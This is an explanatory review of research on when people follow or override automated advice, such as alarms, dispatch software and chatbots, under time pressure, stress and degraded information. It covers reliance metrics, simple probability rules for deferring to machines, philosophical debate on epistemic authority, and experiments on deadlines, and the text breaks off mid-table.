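# Trust in automated advice during crises: when people follow or override machines under time pressure, stress and poor information

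## What does it mean to rely on a machine, and what does a crisis change?

Automated advice is any alarm, classification, forecast or recommendation that a machine produces and a person may act on. In emergencies it comes from smoke detectors, cockpit warnings, software that sorts emergency calls, robots that guide evacuations and, more recently, chatbots. Psychologists, computer scientists and human factors researchers (who study how people work with equipment) try to explain why people sometimes accept bad advice from machines and sometimes reject good advice.

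In an invented example, a dispatcher at an emergency call centre answers a woman whose husband has collapsed. She says he is breathing, but oddly, and the dispatcher thinks he has fainted. Software that listens to the call displays "probable cardiac arrest" and recommends chest compressions. The dispatcher has a few seconds to decide what to do. This software is a decision aid, which means that it recommends or classifies and a person makes the final decision.

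*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting advice settle or shift a decision, whatever one feels about its source. A dispatcher may distrust her software because it was wrong twice last week, yet still follow its advice to order chest compressions, because compressing the chest of a man who has only fainted does far less harm than delay during a cardiac arrest. Or she may trust the software in general but override it now because she can hear the man talking.

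If a dispatcher rejects the software's correct warning that a patient is in cardiac arrest, that is underreliance. If she follows the warning and he has only fainted, that is overreliance. Experimenters usually score both by whether the advice was correct in the particular case. Calibrated reliance instead means following advice when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment, given the stakes, and overriding it otherwise. Someone who does this will still follow some bad advice.

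Much of this vocabulary comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. They called voluntarily switching automation on or off "use", overreliance on it "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without properly considering the effect on human performance. Lee and See added terms for how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is the match between trust and the machine's capability. Researchers often express that capability as reliability, the share of the machine's outputs that are correct under stated conditions. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A dispatcher whose trust matches the software's average reliability can still misjudge when to rely on it if it does well on clear phone lines and badly on noisy ones.

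Automation bias, a narrower idea than overreliance, means using a machine's output in place of checking other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they act on wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, when the software shows no alert, a dispatcher may stop asking about breathing and miss a cardiac arrest.

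In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors. Eighty students did a simulated flight task with 100 events to catch, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong directives on six others. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always accurate. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students with no aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Despite these errors, the aided students responded correctly to more events overall (about 89 of 100, against 84). Similarly, in the 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

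People can rely on a warning system by acting on its alarms and by trusting that its silence means there is no danger. Researchers who study alarms call the first behaviour "compliance" and the second "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual. A system's alarm precision is the probability that an alarm is true once it has sounded. When the danger is rare, precision can be low even if the system's overall reliability is high.

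### What changes in an emergency

Neither of those experiments involved an emergency. A crisis changes several conditions at once, and some of those changes may make people rely on a machine more while others make them rely on it less.

A crisis can leave people without the seconds they need to check an aid against other evidence. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which reliance on automation rose under high time pressure, but they caution that more reliance does not necessarily mean better performance. Lee and See point out that a shortage of time can also prevent reliance, because operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it may not have time to engage it.

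Arousal, the bodily and mental activation that comes with fear or urgency, is separate from time pressure. A family waiting for a flood to reach their house may be frightened for hours. A student racing an experimenter's countdown is hurried but safe. Laboratories can reproduce time pressure much more easily than fear.

Degraded information is evidence that is missing, late, noisy, outdated or false, and it can affect the person, the machine or both. For example, a bad phone line degrades the audio for both a dispatcher and her software, so the software's agreement with her is weaker confirmation than it seems.

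A person in an emergency may also never have seen one like it, and the machine's record in ordinary conditions may not predict how well it will perform. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, describes how the habit of following advice, learned while the advice was good, becomes harmful once its quality drops.

A crisis raises the stakes, and the two possible mistakes may have very unequal consequences. Higher stakes may not make people rely more on the machine. Zhang and colleagues describe a visual search experiment in which participants used an aid more when the experimenters labelled a task difficult, but relied more on their own ability when the difficult task carried a higher reward. This is at most a hint about how people behave in a crisis, because a laboratory reward is a poor substitute for a life at stake.

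Finally, people in a crisis lose feedback on their earlier decisions. A household that evacuates early may never learn whether the warning was right for its street. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot. When they never learned the correct answers, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

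Trained operators and members of the public are prepared differently for these conditions. A pilot or dispatcher has usually practised with the aid, knows some of its faults and has a procedure for overriding it. A hotel guest who hears an automated evacuation message may be dealing with the system for the first time and know nothing about its past errors. The system probably also lacks transparency, meaning that it doesn't show the guest the reasons or data behind its recommendation.

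Experience with automation does not always make people more sceptical of it. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency about automation occurs when manual tasks compete with it for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

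### How researchers measure reliance

A final decision alone shows little about how the advice influenced it. If a dispatcher orders chest compressions after the software recommends them, she may have followed the advice or reached the same view on her own. Researchers therefore ask for a first judgment, show the advice, and then ask for a final judgment. This design comes from research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which used this kind of sequence.

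When the judgment is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is the shift towards the advice divided by the initial distance from it:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a fire commander estimates that 40 people are still in a building, a system that counts phone signals estimates 100, and the commander revises to 55. The commander has moved 15 out of a possible 60, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The weight is undefined if the first estimate already equals the advice. It measures how much the commander relied on the system but not whether that was wise, since 0.25 would be too low if 95 people were inside and too high if there were 40.

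For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people correct their own errors after good advice. Its denominator is every case in which the first judgment was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep a right answer against bad advice. Its denominator is every case in which the first judgment was right and the advice was wrong.

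Cases in which a person's first judgment matches the machine's advice are excluded, because if the person sticks with that judgment, nobody can tell whether the final decision came from the person's own judgment or the advice.

Suppose two dispatchers each judge 40 recorded calls as "arrest" or "no arrest", once before seeing the software's answer and once after. Each dispatcher's first answer matches the software's on 20 calls. On the other 20, the software is right 12 times and the dispatcher 8 times.

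| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the software's answer | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Own errors corrected after good advice | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Right answers kept against bad advice | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Final answers correct | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

A and B switched the same number of times, so a simple count of switches would not show that B is much better at choosing when to switch. A would have done slightly better by always following the software, which would have produced 12 correct answers.

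Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake for a bonus of 12 cents per correct answer. Participants who saw the advice without any explanation corrected 29.6% of their own errors after good advice and kept 71.9% of their right answers against bad advice. They therefore switched about as often when the advice was good (29.6%) as when it was bad (28.1%), and mostly resisted it whatever its quality. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two figures together don't support a conclusion that strong. The experimenters had also picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, so participants lost little by resisting it.

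A high score on one rate can therefore be misleading without the other. A person who refuses all advice scores a perfect 1 on relative self-reliance but 0 on relative AI reliance. Liu found a milder version of this pattern in data from an experiment with art, where participants who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues and ten that used an older one, which counts accepting any wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. The other two studies used a third scheme, which sorts all eight combinations of first judgment, advice and final judgment by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental. Suppose dispatcher A and the software also began with the same wrong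 answer on 4 of the 20 calls where they agreed, and A kept it. A accepted 10 of 12 wrong recommendations (83%) under the older method, and 6 of 8 (75%) under the newer one, which leaves out those 4 calls. A's behaviour is the same in both cases, so a gap of that size between two experiments may come from the definitions alone.

Asking for a first judgment also makes people commit themselves before they see the advice, which a real alarm rarely gives them time to do. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) compared experiments in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in about 200 images, each shown for three-quarters of a second. When students saw the aid's verdict first, they erred on 27% of the images it got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which the researchers read as a tilt towards overreliance. In the other experiments, students answered before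 seeing the verdict, and later chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Because the first result is an error rate and the second is a choice about rewards, the order of advice may not explain the whole reversal. Still, experiments that demand a first judgment may well show less overreliance than a live emergency would.

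The choice of participants also limits the evidence. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the studies listed as a limitation that the tasks had little to do with the participants' expertise or stakes. These results apply more to untrained people in calm conditions than to dispatchers, pilots or clinicians.

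### Why stated trust and behaviour come apart

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than watching them use it, and their answers partly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' questionnaire scores and their tendency to follow an AI's advice, which means the scores account for about 18% of the variation in following.

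People's trust in a machine can differ widely from their reliance on it. The students in Skitka's study thought their aid was about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable, yet they still obeyed most of its wrong directives. High trust ratings can mislead too, as Raees and Papangelis point out, because people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them without showing any sign that they rely on it appropriately.

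Lee and See explain why trust and reliance can differ. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, time, the effort of engaging the machine and self-confidence can all affect whether they do. Two dispatchers with the same trust in the software will act differently if one is more confident in her own judgement. Questionnaires can also miss this variation because one given at the end of a session tends to collect a single overall impression, while people decide whether to rely on the machine case by case.

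Availability also affects whether people rely on a machine. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because it was their only option at two in the morning. A person trapped by a flood who can't get through to the emergency line has an even stronger reason to use a chatbot that answers at once. Low trust reported in a survey is therefore weak evidence that people would ignore such a system in a disaster.

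## When should a person follow a machine if its information is poor too?

A person deciding whether to follow a machine has to compare its chance of being right with their own. Bad conditions can lower both. Smoke that blinds a firefighter may also confuse software that reads the building's cameras, so knowing that the machine has become less accurate doesn't settle whether to follow it. Probability theory gives a standard for the choice, at least in simple cases.

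### When the person and the machine disagree

Suppose a firefighter must judge whether a stairwell is clear or blocked, and both are equally likely beforehand. The machine answers correctly with probability a and the firefighter with probability h. Their errors are independent, which means that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The machine alone is right with probability a(1 − h), and the firefighter alone with probability h(1 − a). Therefore:

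chance that the machine is right when they disagree = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If a is 0.85 and h is 0.70, this is 0.255 / (0.255 + 0.105), or 71%. The table shows how this percentage changes as conditions get worse.

| Conditions | Machine's accuracy (a) | Person's accuracy (h) | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see well | 0.85 | 0.70 | 71% |
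| Smoke hampers only the person | 0.85 | 0.55 | 82% |
| Smoke hampers both | 0.60 | 0.55 | 55% |
| Only the machine degrades | 0.60 | 0.70 | 39% |

The firefighter should override the machine only in the last case. The machine is right 60% of the time in both of the last two rows, but when smoke hampers both the firefighter and the machine, the firefighter is even less accurate. The choice depends on how much accuracy each has lost relative to the other, and under the formula the firefighter should follow the machine whenever a is greater than h.

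Whether a person follows or overrides a machine matters less when the two are about equally accurate. When smoke hampers both, always following the machine gives 60% correct answers and always ignoring it gives 55%. When smoke hampers only the person, the difference is 30 percentage points.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes data that can be used to check the formula. In one of its seven clinical data sets, radiologists classified knee lesions on stored MRI scans, saw a simulated AI's answer and then gave a final answer. On their own, the radiologists were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. They disagreed in 507 cases, and the AI was right in 284 of them (56%), as the formula predicts. But the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 77%, so they would have done better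 by always following the AI.

### When both rely on the same evidence

Agreement between independent judges is strong evidence that they are right. If the machine's accuracy is 0.85 and the firefighter's is 0.70, both are right with probability 0.595 and both are wrong with probability 0.045, so an answer they agree on is right about 93% of the time. But if the firefighter only repeats, imperfectly, what the machine has already used, and her view adds no information to the machine's answer, that answer has an 85% chance of being right whether she agrees or not.

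Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. In another data set that Campagner and colleagues analysed, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to help diagnose colorectal lesions from video clips. The doctor and the tool were both wrong in 13% of cases, about twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent. When they agreed, they were right 83% of the time, but with independent errors that figure would have been 90%.

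When a person and a machine disagree, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right, and so is the one to favour, however strongly their errors are correlated. Correlation does limit what the two can achieve together. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when errors are negatively correlated, so that each tends to be right where the other is wrong, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement in expected results.

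People may not notice that a machine's advice draws on evidence they already have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already reflects key test results, and so counts those results twice. Economists call this error correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and a machine that each see some of the same pool of clues. If the person already has more than half of the machine's clues, ignores this overlap and gives the machine full weight, a sufficiently weak machine will make her less accurate than she would be alone. Someone who trusts the machine less gives the shared clues less extra weight, so some distrust can help here.

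Under the model's formula, though, a person who is right 70% of the time on her own and gives the machine full weight loses only about one percentage point of accuracy at most. Double counting may distort her confidence more. If she feels 93% sure when she should feel 85% sure, she may skip a check she needed.

Kong and colleagues estimated overlaps of only 7% and 13% between online workers and two chatbots answering exam questions. The overlap is probably much larger between a dispatcher and software that listen to the same bad phone line.

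Agreement can also mislead people who consult more than one machine. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with two AI systems. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

### When the danger is rare

The disagreement formula assumes that both answers were equally likely to begin with, which is seldom true of alarms. Suppose a fire is present during 1% of a detector's readings, and the detector sounds in 95% of fires and in 5% of cases without one. In 10,000 readings, the 100 with a fire produce 95 alarms and the 9,900 without one produce 495. Alarm precision, the share of alarms that signal a real fire, is therefore 95 out of 590, or about 16%.

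The detector gives the correct signal 95% of the time, yet five out of six alarms are false. Its silence is much more reliable. Only 5 of the 9,410 silent readings miss a fire, so someone who trusts the silence will be wrong roughly once in 1,900 times.

A crisis can change the base rate, which is how common the danger was before the alarm. If an earthquake raises the chance of fire to 20%, the same detector's precision rises to 83%, provided the shaking has not damaged it. If dust from the earthquake also doubles its false alarm rate to 10%, precision is still 70%. An operator who has learned from months of false alarms that the detector is usually wrong could therefore trust it too little after the earthquake. The opposite mistake, base rate neglect, is to treat the alarm as 95% certain because it detects 95% of fires. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that such human biases may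 compound the errors of a biased AI.

Whether to act on an alarm also depends on the stakes. Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real. Acting costs C for certain, while doing nothing costs L with probability p. A person who wants the lowest expected loss should therefore act when pL is greater than C, or:

p > C / L

If a fire would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary evacuation, the threshold is 5%. People should leave at a 16% chance of fire, even though the alarm is probably false. If stopping a factory line costs a quarter of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 25%, and the operator should not stop the line on the alarm alone.

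A weak machine can be valuable to someone who has weak evidence of a different kind. Suppose the factory operator also smells smoke. She would smell it in 80% of fires, and 10% of the time when there is no fire. The chance of fire would be 7.5% given the smell alone and 16% given the alarm alone. If their errors are independent, the chance given both is 61%, well above her threshold. Amin and colleagues make the same point about a rare disease, where neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's may be enough on its own to justify treatment, although each adds a great deal to the other.

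Stakes can also reverse the choice that the disagreement formula supports. Suppose a dispatcher is right 70% of the time and her software has dropped to 60%. The software reports a cardiac arrest, but she thinks the man has fainted. The chance of an arrest is 39%, so the software is probably wrong. But if chest compressions are worthwhile at any chance above 10%, she should order them anyway. If she suspects an arrest and the software reports a faint, she should also order compressions, which means overriding the software in this case even though both accuracies are the same as before.

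### When checking is worth the delay

Besides following or overriding the machine, a person can often look for more evidence before deciding. Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that using it could achieve. By that definition, a check that could not change the decision has no value, even if it is reassuring.

Take an office where the alarm has sounded and the occupants would otherwise leave. Someone could look into the next room and find out for certain whether there is a fire. Let K be the extra harm that the delay would cause if there is one. Leaving at once costs C. Looking first costs C + K if the fire is real and nothing if it is not, so its expected cost is p(C + K). Looking is worthwhile when that is less than C, or:

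K < C(1 − p) / p

Suppose evacuating does 1 unit of harm and prevents 20 units if there is a fire. At a 16% chance of fire, looking first is worthwhile if the delay would add less than about 5.2 units of harm in a real fire. If a real fire would do 2 more units of harm each minute, looking is worthwhile for two minutes but not for three. After the earthquake, when the chance of fire is 83%, looking is worthwhile for only about six seconds.

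The condition is different for a person who would otherwise do nothing, such as the factory operator. If checking takes little effort, she should do it whenever stopping the line late would still prevent more loss than it causes.

Checks become less reliable in a crisis too. Suppose the person looking into the next room would see 80% of fires and wrongly report one 10% of the time when there is none. If he reports that the room is clear, the chance of fire falls from 16% to 4.1%, just below the 5% threshold, so people can stay. Now suppose smoke lets him see only 70% of fires. A clear report would leave the chance of fire at 6%, so everyone should leave whatever he says, and the check is no longer useful even though he still sees most fires.

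### Whether anyone can apply the standard

Hurried people rarely know any of these numbers, and even the students in Skitka's flight experiment misjudged their aid's accuracy.

Kong and colleagues tested how much accuracy people might gain by better calculating when to follow an AI. They used data from ChatBench, an online experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. Participants who worked with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, followed it in 70% of disagreements. The researchers simulated a rule that selected whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's measured accuracy on that question. Under this rule, participants would have followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, and accuracy would have risen from 85.1% to 87.7%.

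With a weaker AI, Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. Kong and colleagues explain that people could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. The rule also had an advantage that nobody has in an emergency, because the researchers could measure the AI's accuracy by asking it the same question up to 50 times.

A machine's average accuracy may also not hold in a new kind of event, such as a chemical fire. But a person does not always need to know exactly how accurate it is there. If a firefighter can barely see and is only 55% accurate herself, she should follow a machine that is usually 85% accurate unless she has reason to think its accuracy has fallen by about 30 points.

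Sometimes a person has specific information that the machine lacks. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A warden who has seen a fire in a stairwell should ignore a guidance system that sends people there, however accurate the system is on average.

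People may wrongly believe they know something decisive that the machine does not. Campagner and colleagues considered a person who uses an AI that is more accurate on average and who never changes an answer on which both agree. They proved that the pair will outperform both the AI alone and the person alone only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. The pair failed to do this in four of their seven clinical data sets. In all four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and most of the overrides were mistakes. In the knee study, radiologists kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times. They had some useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they could not reliably tell when they had it.

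### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

A person can lose accuracy by following a machine too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to separate these losses. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person chooses the AI's answer, and compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information as well as possible.

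The two dispatchers from the earlier example each disagreed with the software on 20 calls and switched to its answer on 15, but A finished with 11 correct answers and B with 17. Suppose the sound on each call was clear enough for an ideal listener to tell who was right. That listener would get all 20 right, while someone who always followed the software would get 12, so good judgment could add at most 8 correct answers.

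An ideal listener who had to switch exactly 15 times would make the 12 good switches and 3 bad ones, and would score 17. The method uses that score to divide up the loss:

- Reliance loss comes from following the software too often or too rarely. For both dispatchers it is (20 − 17) / 8, or 0.375.
- Discrimination loss comes from choosing the wrong calls on which to follow it. For A it is (17 − 11) / 8, or 0.75. For B it is zero.

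Telling A to trust the software less would not fix her main problem, which is that she can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. The best score a listener could expect also depends on how much information the recordings contained. If they contained no hint of who was right, even an ideal listener could expect only 12 correct answers, and B's 17 would be luck.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led participants to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more. The main estimate probably exaggerates this larger effect because it treats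 the ideal decision-maker almost as if they knew the outcomes in advance, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

A change in procedure can also affect the two losses differently. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished its good advice from bad.

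### Should expert advice replace one's own reasons?

In a related philosophical dispute about experts, Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a view called preemption. On this view, if I conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth, the fact that they believe something should replace my own reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. She allows that objects such as satellite navigation systems can have this kind of authority.

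Her argument, which she adapts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. Someone who always follows a more reliable source will be right as often as that source, and someone who sometimes overrides it will be right less often. This holds when a person has no way to tell one disagreement from another. A firefighter who is right 70% of the time will be right 85% of the time if she always follows a machine that is 85% accurate, but only 77.5% of the time if she follows it in a random half of their disagreements.

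Critics reply that people can often tell disagreements apart, because they have reasons the expert never considered. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet as a trainee pilot. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed, but the instructor had apparently never heard his reasons.

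Constantin and Grundmann defend preemption by limiting the expert's domain. They argue that if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible and a layperson looks up and sees nothing, the question is no longer within the astronomer's expertise, because the layperson has an equally good method of answering it. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority when the layperson looked up and saw the comet.

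The critics' case is weaker when the person and the expert agree. Dormandy argues that an expert's opinion and one's own separate reason together support a belief better than the expert's opinion alone. That is true only if one's own reason adds information to the expert's opinion. If the firefighter only repeats information the machine has already used, she has a reason for her belief, but it adds nothing to the machine's 85%.

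Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to machines and sides with the critics. He argues that people should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There are signs of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
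- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

A person can apply these tests without knowing any probabilities, which makes them more practical in an emergency than the formulas. The last test needs care, since the radiologists who overrode the AI presumably thought they had good reasons too.

Lange believes that few current systems meet his standard for authority, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the idea that AI can be an authority against a recent critic, but the question is still in dispute. A machine can be worth following even if it is not an authority. A hotel guest who can only guess between two exits will be right half the time, and so should follow a guidance system that is right 60% of the time if they have no better information.

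## Do time pressure and stress make people follow advice more?

Time pressure depends on how much time a person has compared with how much the task requires. Twenty seconds is plenty of time to read a gauge but far too little to examine a chest X-ray. If a five-second limit makes no difference in an experiment, the reason may be that the task takes only four seconds.

Short deadlines usually make people less accurate when they decide without advice. They also make people follow a machine's advice more in some experiments but not others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether time runs short before or after the advice appears, and on whether people have to spend time getting it.

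### Matching faces in two seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recruited 129 people online and showed them 78 pairs of photographs of unfamiliar faces. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, as a passport officer does. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People with no time limit typically take 5 or 6 seconds per pair, so 10 seconds put little pressure on participants and 2 seconds put a lot.

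After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer and said how sure they were. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's verdict and gave a final answer. They had unlimited time for both answers but could not look at the faces again. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3%), and the researchers told participants this figure. It made two errors in each block of 26 pairs.

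| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Pairs on which people switched | Switches as a share of first errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 48% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 49% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 46% |

The second and last columns follow from averages that Hua and colleagues published. Advice raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points after two-second views and 12 points after ten-second views, a statistically significant difference. People also switched more often when they had seen the faces only briefly. At every time limit, though, they scored well below the 92.3% they would have reached by copying every verdict.

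Based on the published counts, accuracy rose from about 67% to 83% when the system was right and fell from roughly 45% to 27% when it was wrong. Relative to initial accuracy, the fall after wrong advice was 44% with two-second views, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. This pattern suggests that time pressure made wrong advice more harmful, but the effect was not statistically significant, and two errors per block are too few to establish whether it is real.

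Participants' confidence predicted whether they switched to the system's answer far better than the accuracy of the advice did. For pairs where they had said they were guessing, they switched 30% of the time when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. For pairs where they had felt definite, they switched 6.7% of the time in both cases.

Hua and colleagues had already run the experiment once with a different set of faces. The results were in the same direction but not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspected that participants had done too well on their own for the advice to help much, and they chose a different test for the second attempt. Their explanation is plausible, but only one of the two attempts showed a clear effect, and that effect was small.

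### Deadlines in other tasks

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 professionals who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

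The researchers used a variant of the weight of advice, in which 1 again means full adoption. The score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This does not necessarily mean the AI had more influence, because the score counts any change between the two sessions, including a change away from the AI's estimate. It could also rise if hurried estimates vary more from one day to the next.

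Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The judgment was whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the sample, a threshold used in genetic testing. Participants made this switch in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and the same number without it. The countdown may have made these errors more severe, since the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 points without it. But individual errors varied so widely that, with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

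Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), found no increase in reliance under a time limit. They study cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. In their second experiment, 485 people tried to solve seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. On six of the puzzles they could open a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give the right answer or the tempting one at random. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the others had no limit.

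The time limit made the puzzles harder. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, accuracy was 47% without the limit and 33% with it. Yet hurried participants opened the chatbot slightly less often (on 50% of puzzles, against 54%). Once they opened it, they followed wrong answers about as often as unhurried participants did (72% against 75%) and right answers less often (67% against 80%). The limit did not reliably change how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

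The time it takes to use a chatbot may explain part of this result. Participants had to type a question and read the reply within the 30-second limit, and the researchers scored unfinished puzzles as wrong. People receive alarms without asking, so a deadline may affect reliance on them differently.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared a deadline with financial pressure. In the study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's advice. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds. Some workers also saw an explanation of the advice, either highlighted words in the review or a short text written by ChatGPT.

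People threatened with losing money spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but they did not consistently use the advice better. Workers who saw highlighted words corrected more of their own errors after good advice than they did without the threat. Those who saw ChatGPT's explanations corrected fewer under the threat and also abandoned more right answers after bad advice.

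Workers had 30 seconds, about as long as they normally took, but under the deadline they averaged 20. They also became less accurate. Those who saw explanations corrected fewer of their own errors when the advice was good and kept fewer of their right answers when it was bad. Haduong and Smith suggest that stressed workers relied on the AI more. That would explain the lost right answers, but it should also have led to more corrections. The hurried workers seem instead to have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

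The study's statistical model links pressure with people keeping fewer of their correct answers when given bad advice. However, it uses a single coefficient for all the pressure conditions, so it can't show whether the deadline or the penalty was responsible.

### When the advice comes before the person's own answer

In most of these experiments, people formed a judgment before they saw the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared that arrangement with showing the advice from the start. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Under time pressure, participants saw one timer for the whole session and another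 for each alien, with a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. In the scores below, an inferior medicine counts as half a mark.

| Advice | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per alien without timers | Seconds per alien with timers | Bad advice accepted without timers | Bad advice accepted with timers |
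|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Shown from the start | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
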